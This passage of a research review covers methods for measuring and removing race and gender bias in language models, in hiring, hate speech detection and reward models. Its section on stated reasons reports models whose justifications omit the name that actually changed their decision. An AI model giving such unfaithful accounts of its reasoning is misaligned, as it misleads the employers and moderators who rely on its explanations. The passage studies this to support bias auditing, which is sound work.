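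Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, made the selection of features cheaper. Their method, CircuitLasso, trains a linear classifier directly on the autoencoder features of a single layer. The loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero:

L = L′ + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here L′ is again the ordinary loss, and wᵢ is the weight of feature *i*. As in SHIFT, a person examines the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender.

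Yin and colleagues compared the two methods on Pythia-70M and two larger open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. CircuitLasso was seven to eight times faster, taking under two minutes on the largest model, compared with 15 for SHIFT. These times exclude manual inspection, which may well take longer than either method, so the proportional saving in total time is smaller.

The table shows their results for the Gemma models, in per cent. "Sparse probe" is a classifier that uses only a few autoencoder features.

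| Classifier | Occupation, 2B | Worst group, 2B | Occupation, 9B | Worst group, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| Sparse probe | 90.5 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
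| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Without retraining, both methods did far worse than the two simple baselines, but their gender accuracy was close to 50%, so the classifiers had mostly stopped using gender. They did worse perhaps because removing the features biased them towards predicting one occupation, which retraining the last layer could correct. With retraining, both methods matched the classifier trained on balanced data. On Gemma-2-9B, though, the concept bottleneck and the sparse probe had about the same worst-group accuracy without manual inspection of features.

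Researchers now also use SHIFT to evaluate autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with either a language model or a probe trained to predict gender. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing the features achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

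By this formula, the SHIFT result on Pythia without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025) added product reviews to the test and found that the features chosen by probes agreed well with the judgements of people and language models. *Aligned Training* (2026) used the same test to compare ways of training autoencoders. Automatic selection does not depend on one person's judgement, but a gender probe needs gender labels, so this version cannot find a bias that nobody has thought of.

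### Removing stereotypes but keeping recognition

Representing gender or race can be useful in a model, for example to recognise minority names when translating or searching for information. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether removing features can reduce stereotypes without damaging this ability. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to match names and professions with demographic labels, in lists of eight, rather than training a classifier on biographies.

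For names, they measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the model's answers departed from an even split between groups, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(c) log (P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of answers that name group *c*, and R(c) is the share that group would have in an even split. With two genders and logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if half the answers for a profession are "female", 0.19 if three-quarters are, and 1 if all are.

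The edits removed up to 100 features from each layer, chosen in different ways. Attribution selects features that strongly affect the model's answer, and correlation selects features that tend to be active when a particular group is involved. The table shows changes relative to the unedited model.

| Features removed | Stereotyping of professions | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution on names | −6.1% | +0.8% |
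| Race, by attribution on names | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, by correlation on professions | Little improvement | −14.5% |
| Race, features chosen by both methods | Up to 95% more, or higher | Maintained |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition are "mechanistically independent". The result for race partly supports this, since a third of the measured stereotyping disappeared with a small loss of accuracy. The evidence for gender is weak, because 94% of the stereotyping remained and most professions did not change at all. An edit with so little effect is unlikely to damage recognition, whether or not the two are independent. Even the edit for race had uneven effects, reducing stereotyping of engineers and sheriffs but increasing it for janitors and carpenters.

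The best way to choose features also depended on the attribute. When the model matched professions with levels of education, removing features chosen by correlation reduced its deviation from real US employment data by 30.7%, while removing features chosen by attribution increased it by 75.5% because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything.

Many of the features chosen by attribution responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, not to words about race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses such language as a proxy for competence and associates it with particular groups. A person using SHIFT would probably keep these features in an occupation classifier, because academic language is good evidence that someone is a professor.

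## Race and gender in hiring decisions by language models

An employer can paste a résumé into a prompt and ask a language model whether to interview the candidate. A model that answers "yes" or "no" is a classifier, but the employer did not train it and cannot edit its training data. This rules out NLPGuard, counterfactual data augmentation and every other method that changes that data. The employer can still change the input, for example by removing names, or add instructions to the prompt. Someone with a copy of the model can also change its activations, the vectors it computes while processing the text. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* that customers who use models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini through a company's servers cannot change the activations.

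### Four anti-bias instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with instructions. They gave each of 111 real résumés from IT workers four identities, using names and pronouns that suggest a Black or white woman or man, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)". The rest of the résumé stayed the same, so this is an identity swap. Each prompt included one of four instructions:

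- A reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
- A warning not to discriminate either for or against historically disadvantaged groups, because this would have legal consequences for the company.
- A request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements.
- A long statement warning that a hiring system might favour one group "even with good intentions".

With a short prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates, averaged over the four instructions, differed by at most 2 percentage points in all seven models tested. The largest gender gap was in GPT-4o, where the interview rate was about 4 points higher for women than for men. Karvonen and Marks report no results without an instruction, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed to these small gaps.

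### Company details and a "top 10%" rule

They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, for three commercial models, averaged over the four instructions. In the last two columns, the models had to write a justification before answering.

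| Model | Short prompt | Details about Meta | Meta, with reasoning | Meta, with reasoning and "top 10%" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

The first two figures for Claude are for Claude 4 Sonnet and the last two are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the "top 10%" rule. Karvonen and Marks say the bias disappeared when the models gave reasons, but this is clearly true only of Gemini.

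Mistral Small, an open model, had the largest average gap. It rose from 2 points with the short prompt to almost 12 with the details about Meta. Under one of the four instructions, the gap reached 15. Whenever the realistic prompts produced a clear bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing all diversity-related language from Meta's text made little difference.

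Differences in percentage points can understate the effect when a model accepts few people. Under the "top 10%" rule and the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o selected 12.6% of women and 6.3% of men for interviews. The gap is only about 6 percentage points, but a woman was twice as likely as a man to get an interview.

The short prompt may have hidden an existing bias. Gemma-2 27B, for instance, accepted 95% of candidates in that test, so a name could change how favourably it rated someone without changing the answer. A stricter prompt leaves more candidates near the cutoff, where a name can change the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Small interviewed roughly a third of candidates under each of the first two instructions, but its race gap was 14 points under one and 4 under the other.

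Some evidence suggests that other models contain hidden differences between demographic groups. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, subtracted a model's average activations for sentences by beginners from those for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" to get a direction that represents expertise. Shifting Gemma-2-9B's activations away from expertise cut its hiring rate on the same kind of task from 78% to 53%, so the direction affects its decisions. Changing only a person's demographic details could shift a model's activations along this direction even when its answers showed no difference between groups.

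### The models' stated reasons

Reading the models' justifications did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons at length before answering. In the setting they tested, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decisions on 63 résumés depended on the name, but its responses never mentioned this.

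In one case, the résumé described about 20 years of IT work in the military. When it had a Black woman's name, Claude concluded that the experience, engineering degree and leadership deserved an interview. When it had a white man's name, Claude rejected it, citing its dated format and the lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a reviewer would have to see both versions to notice the problem.

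### A college as a proxy for race

Karvonen and Marks tested whether deleting names from résumés is enough to prevent bias. They added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing in the same two cities.

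All four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges when the prompt included the details about Meta. The gap was 7.6 points in both Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small, and between 2 and 3 points in the other two. A college can also signal prestige or a particular academic focus, so race may not fully explain these gaps.

### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of the four open models with a technique called affine concept editing. They took the directions for race and gender from artificial decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023, not from the résumés. For each attribute, and at each layer of the model, the method works as follows:

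1. Run the model on texts about each of two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations over all the words. This gives two vectors, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies. Scale the result to length 1 to get a direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
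4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation *v* to this midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, suppose the averages are (6, 8) and (3, 4), and all the numbers vary equally. The difference is (3, 4), so *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 10 and 5 along this direction, and their midpoint is 7.5. An activation of (10, 5) lies at 10, so the method subtracts 2.5 times *u* and leaves (8.5, 3), which lies at 7.5. The method moves every other activation to 7.5 along this direction too, without changing it in any perpendicular direction.

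Null-space projection, the earlier method for removing gender from biographies, would instead set the position along *u* to zero, giving (4, −3). Zero can be far from any value the model normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on Gemma-3, the model could no longer give valid answers.

Editing to the midpoint reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every case, and typically to under 1. The table shows the percentage of candidates of each race offered interviews with the details about Meta included, averaged over the four instructions, and percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

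| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

The models lost little general ability, except for Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.7 points. The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. Mistral Small selected far fewer Black candidates for interviews than before and about the same share of white candidates. Gemma-3 12B selected both groups at higher rates than it had selected either group before the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but removing a preference for one group does not explain why both groups' rates would rise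 that far. An employer would have to check how selective a model is after editing it.

The averages are low partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, so its average gender gap was below 1. With so few résumés, 5.4 points amounts to 12 decisions, so some of this variation may be chance.

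In the college test, the gap in Gemma-3 12B went from 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 2.1 in favour of the white ones, and the gap in Mistral Small ended at 1.0 in favour of the white ones. The race direction came from other texts that didn't mention these four colleges, so its success here is the best evidence that the models had treated the colleges as a sign of race.

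### Steering with a single vector

In November 2026, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran introduced a more general method in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. They aim for counterfactual fairness, which means that a prediction would be the same if the person belonged to another group. They measure violations by the average change in predicted probability when race changes.

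They first make a second version of each person's record, either by changing only the race or by having a language model also change whatever it thinks race would affect. They switch off the model's layers one at a time to find the one that contributes most to the race effect. The difference between that layer's activations for the two versions, scaled to length 1, gives a steering vector *v*. When the model runs, they change the layer's activations *a* to

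a′ = a + αv

where α sets the strength. Affine editing moves activations to a fixed point, whereas here the developer has to find an α that reduces the race effect without costing too much accuracy.

Anderson and colleagues tested this on tables rather than text, using data on urinary infections in children and the COMPAS data on reoffending. They learned vectors from each dataset and tested each on both. The race effect fell in seven of eight combinations, by 0.02 to 0.15, and accuracy fell by up to 5.5 points. In the eighth, where both the vector and the test data came from COMPAS, the effect rose by 0.17.

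A vector from the medical data reduced the race effect in COMPAS, which suggests that the model represents race similarly in both tasks. But switching off the chosen layer removed only 1.6% of the race effect, so that layer contributed very little to it. It is also unknown whether the method would work on résumés. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods do not reliably give groups equal outcomes, and proposes using reinforcement learning to find the edit.

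### Newer models and other hiring questions

The models that Karvonen and Marks tested are now more than a year old. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, and asked the models to answer in one word whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview.

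GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. No later model significantly favoured white candidates or men, and most of them favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. That is encouraging, but the prompt gave only basic facts about the job, and the earlier models also looked fair when given a short prompt.

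The gaps also understate how often decisions depended on the name. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black candidates by 3.0 points overall, but changing the name changed its answer for 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these changes cancelled out. Some may have nothing to do with race, because two names from the same group could also get different answers. The study did not compare names within a group.

The direction of the bias also depends on the question. Gerszberg and colleagues asked older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, whether to hire a candidate and how much to pay. Women were 14% more likely than men to get the job, but most of the models offered them less money. Asking for reasons made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people, but neither that nor adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion consistently reduced the bias.

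Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap with 2,484 résumés and five models. Every model estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions of the résumés, whether prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The résumés also described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". A smaller test separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

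Hiring recommendations do not always favour women and minorities. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed the job advertisement instead of the candidate. Six small models recommended women less strongly than men for jobs whose advertisements used words such as "competitive". They also gave non-white candidates lower scores when an advertisement asked for "seamless cultural fit". The prompts stated each candidate's gender or race outright, which triggers the bias more easily than a name would.

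### Removing names and other clues

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested two ways to reduce gender differences in how language models score résumés. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, each under 12 women's and 12 men's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to completely disregard the name and gender reduced this gap by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. Using a filter to replace the names with a placeholder almost eliminated the gap.

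This last result was inevitable once the filter had caught every name, because the women's and men's résumés were then identical. Real women and men write different résumés, and the test does not cover those differences. The placeholder also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the clues to ethnicity and gender that remain in résumés without names. They wrote 100 such résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of women or men from four ethnic groups. Language models could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly. For Gemini 3 Flash, macro F1 was 0.97 with all the clues but 0.13 without the languages. Activities and hobbies were the main clues to gender.

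Eighteen models then compared each résumé with a version that left out this information. On average, the most successful group's share of wins was 6.5 percentage points higher than the least successful group's. Résumés that suggested the candidate was a Chinese man did best most often, and those that suggested an Indian or Malay candidate tended to do worst. Some clues, such as membership of a robotics club, could be relevant to a job. But when only the languages differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested, although no job required a particular language.

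In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found a much smaller effect on decisions. They kept the stated language the same in 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney and varied only the text about community activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time, yet average suitability scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Like the results from the probes inside BERT, this shows that a model able to infer an attribute does not necessarily use it.

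They also showed how a test can create an apparent bias. When the models had to choose between two résumés, they mostly picked whichever came first, and candidates from minority groups seemed to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and swapped the order of the résumés, so this problem does not explain their results. The two studies used different groups, clues and models, any of which could explain why they disagree.

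### Anonymising the input or editing the model

Anonymisation works with any model and is easy to check, because a name that is not in the prompt cannot affect the answer. Its weakness is that the remaining clues to race and gender are often useful. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla et al., 2026) describes a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read CVs. The tool removes names, addresses and birth dates but keeps the names of institutions, because these help to judge whether a candidate suits the post.

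Editing a model's activations can reduce the influence of such a clue without deleting it, as in the college test. But this requires access to the activations and a direction for every attribute. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and female with male candidates. An employer can't confirm that the edit worked by reading the prompt, so the employer needs to test the model by swapping candidates' identities on its own résumés and job descriptions.

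The two approaches can be combined, as in the college test, where the résumés had no names before the edit. None of these studies measured whether either approach helps an employer choose better candidates, which would require résumés from people whose later job performance is known.

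## Changing only the target group in hate speech detection by language models

Swapping the identity in a hate speech example changes whom the text attacks, whereas swapping it in a résumé changes whom the language model is judging. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song (2026) gave four language models sentences that differed only in which of seven groups they targeted, and compared the verdicts.

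The sentences come from *HateCheck*, a test suite of 3,728 short texts by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Five annotators labelled each text, and the researchers dropped texts on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. Many texts come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", so every group appears in the same sentences. On these templates, a BERT classifier trained on tweets correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups.

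Wang and Song used the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. In September 2026 they prompted DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash to label each text and give a confidence score and a brief reason.

### Excess error within a template

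For template *t* and group *g*, let e(t, g) be 1 if the model's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The excess error of the group is

Δ(g) = average over templates of [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the six other groups h]

Suppose a model misses "I really can't stand women like you" but flags the other six versions. For this template, the excess is 1 for women and −1/6 for each other group. If the model misses all seven versions, the excess is zero for every group. The measure therefore shows which groups a model treats worse than others, but not how well it detects hate speech overall.

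Comparing error rates between groups in the ordinary way mixes the effect of the identity term with the effect of the surrounding text. For some groups only, HateCheck includes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. A model that wrongly flagged all of these and made no other mistakes would have a higher false positive rate for those groups, even if swapping one group's name for another never changed the model's classification. Its excess error would be zero, because that measure uses only sentences that exist for every group.

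### Missed attacks on women

Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the true positive and true negative rates over all of HateCheck. The next column gives the share of hateful templates for which the verdict depended on the target group. The last column gives the excess rate of missed hate speech for women in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Verdict depends on group | Excess misses for women |
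|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

MiniMax had the lowest accuracy but treated the groups most alike. Hy4 missed nearly one in ten of the template statements about women but only about one in a hundred of those about other groups. Yet catching all 32 hateful statements about women that it missed would have raised its balanced accuracy by only about 0.006. Its miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for statements about immigrants.

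Nine of Hy4's 32 misses were sentences with altered spelling. Hy4 tended to miss both a sentence and its misspelled copies, which suggests a consistent weakness rather than random error. These copies make some templates near-duplicates, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the intervals show.

Some swaps may also change the meaning. "I really am just going to murder that woman" could be a threat against a particular person whose sex is irrelevant, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person being trans. Such swaps resemble Garg and colleagues' asymmetric counterfactuals, in which the correct label depends on the group. But HateCheck's annotators agreed that its statements about women were hateful, and "Women are just so sickening," which Hy4 failed to flag, is not ambiguous.

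### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song compared the models' reasons for different versions of the same template. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but described the version about trans people as a strong aversion to transgender individuals "as a group".

They used text patterns to find such contrasts automatically. A template counted if the reason for the missed version denied that the text attacked a group, or treated it as personal, while the reason for at least one correctly flagged version cited protected status. Hy4 showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women but flagged the same statement about other groups. DeepSeek showed it in 9 of 16 such templates, GLM in 4 of 6 and MiniMax in 0 of 2.

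They interpret this as a shift in the models' definition of hate speech. However, much of the contrast may follow from the labels. Once a model has labelled a text "non-hateful", its reason has to explain why the text isn't hate speech, and calling the text personal is an obvious explanation. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so the models may have generated the label first. Hy4 gave the same kind of reason for 60% of its misses about immigrants, so the pattern is not specific to women.

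The models' other errors also cast doubt on the stated reason. All four models misclassified the same 26 texts, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." The models flagged these 24 as hate speech, but HateCheck does not. If being personal were enough to make a statement non-hateful, the models should not have flagged at least the attacks on individuals.

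### What a stated reason can prove

Swapping the target group proves that the identity term affected the verdict. The models also justified their verdicts inconsistently, which matters to a moderator who relies on those explanations but does not reveal how the models reached the verdicts.

A language model's explanation can omit a factor that influenced its answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

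To measure this mismatch, they estimated how much each piece of information changed the model's answers and how often its explanations cited that information. The correlation between the two was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only 30 questions about social bias, these estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. The two GPT models consistently left people's social identity out of their explanations, whether or not it had affected the answer. An explanation that doesn't mention a group is therefore little evidence that the model ignored it.

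Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. One language model suggests attributes that might matter and writes two versions of each application, with and without the attribute. The method reports a hidden bias if the attribute significantly changes the target model's decisions but the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one such case, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the other.

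A stated reason is still useful as a prediction to test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when someone edits the prompt. In one example, Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the errors. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, which supports the explanation.

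The same approach would work for Hy4. If Hy4 doesn't flag "I really can't stand women like you" because the sentence seems to address one person, it should flag "I really can't stand women". If it flags neither, that explanation is wrong or incomplete. Looking inside the model may not be a quicker way to test the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model three tools for reading another model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, and none of them helped it predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone.

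### Adding a definition of hate speech

Wang and Song also added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. The definition did not close the gap, but the experiment does not support their conclusion that it left the gap unchanged. Neither of the two larger reductions was statistically significant, but the interval for DeepSeek runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have had an effect.

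The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting attacks on immigrants. The excess rose significantly, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists "national or ethnic origin" but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 statements it had previously caught. Its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants. That reason is more credible here because the misses appeared only after the researchers added the definition. Adding "immigration status" to the list would test this explanation directly.

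### Over-flagging and reclaimed slurs

Some groups also seemed to get more false alarms, judging by the raw error rates. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, or three or four of the 96 sentences. Most of the other differences also shrank towards zero.

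The remaining difference for GLM is small and uncertain, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8 points. But an assessment of harm should still include the reclaimed slurs, even though the controlled comparison excludes them. A filter that removes these words silences members of the groups that use them, even if it treats the names of all groups alike.

Some false alarms affected all groups about equally. MiniMax flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 texts that quote hate speech to condemn it. An older model, Llama-3, did far worse, getting 94% of such texts wrong in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025).

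### Training a model to treat groups alike

Since a better prompt did not close the gap, a developer might try changing the model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this during reinforcement learning. At this stage of training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

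Researchers found that training a language model with a reward model can itself create bias. They gave a reward model identical answers and changed only the race or sex in the prompt. The score was higher for the white version in 69% of comparisons and for the male version in 74%. A constant bonus for one group does no harm in the training method they used, because that method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave slightly higher scores to answers written for the group named in the prompt, which trains the language model to answer the groups differently.

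Their first remedy, Reward Expectation Matching, penalises a difference between the average rewards for the two versions of a prompt:

L = ½ (μ − μ′)²

Here μ is the average reward for answers to prompt *x*, and μ′ is the average for answers to *x*′, which names the other group. The weakness is that a constant bonus for one group now affects the penalty. Suppose the model gives women and men equally good answers, but the reward model adds 2 points to every answer to the male prompt. The averages might be 5 and 7, so the penalty is 2 although the answers need no correction.

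The improved version compares both sets of answers under the same prompt:

L = ½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

In this formula, *r* is the reward, *y* and *y*′ are answers to the two prompts, and τ swaps words such as "she" and "he" so that an answer fits the other prompt. In the example, both sets of answers score 5 under the female prompt and 7 under the male one, so the penalty is zero. If the answers written for men scored 1 point higher under both prompts, the penalty would be ½ + ½ = 1.

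Demir and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or sex. They applied the penalty only to pairs for which the answer should not depend on the group, such as requests for cooking instructions. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but increased its bias. With the improved penalty, the model was similarly helpful and received the best scores for equal treatment from three language models acting as judges, though the judges agreed only moderately. The penalties slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it.

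They also tried penalising differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts, much like Garg and colleagues' logit pairing. This worked well on questions with fixed answers but poorly on open-ended ones. For example, when asked about the role of a change-management executive, the model made promoting gender inclusion part of the job for a woman but not for a man. The simpler penalty might be enough for a hate speech classifier, which outputs only a label, but the study did not test hate speech detection and covered only two of the seven groups in HateCheck's templates.

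### Attributing bias to the final layer

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a method for finding the numbers in the model's final vector that contribute most to bias and fixing them at a constant value whenever the model runs. The method doesn't change the prompt or the training.

It first looks for words that make the model guess a person's group confidently. It measures confidence by the entropy H of the model's probabilities for the groups, which is lower when the guess is more confident. For gender, adjectives such as "gentle" and "nurturing" had the strongest effect on Llama-3.1.

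They then apply Integrated Gradients in two directions. The forward version attributes 1/H to each number in the final vector, to find the numbers that make the model guess a group from a stereotyped word. The backward version starts with sentences that name different groups and finds the numbers that make the model associate different words with them. The backward version is closer to hate speech detection, where the group is known and should not change the classification.

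On the Bias in Bios biographies, the backward version reduced Llama-3.1's combined gap from 28.5 points to 6.5 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The forward version left the gap at 26.4, and five existing methods had barely changed it. The benefits were smaller on StereoSet, which tests whether a model selects stereotyped sentences. For gender, Llama-3.1 selected the stereotype 77% of the time before the edit and about 70% of the time with the backward version (50% would be neutral).

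The researchers tried 20 combinations to choose how many of the vector's numbers to fix (10% to 40%) and which constant to use. StereoSet had too few religion examples to set some aside for testing, so the religion results probably look better than they would on new data. Stronger edits generally reduced bias more but also made the model more likely to prefer meaningless sentences. Because the edit applies to every input, it could weaken a hate speech detector's response to a group's name even where the name makes the sentence hateful.
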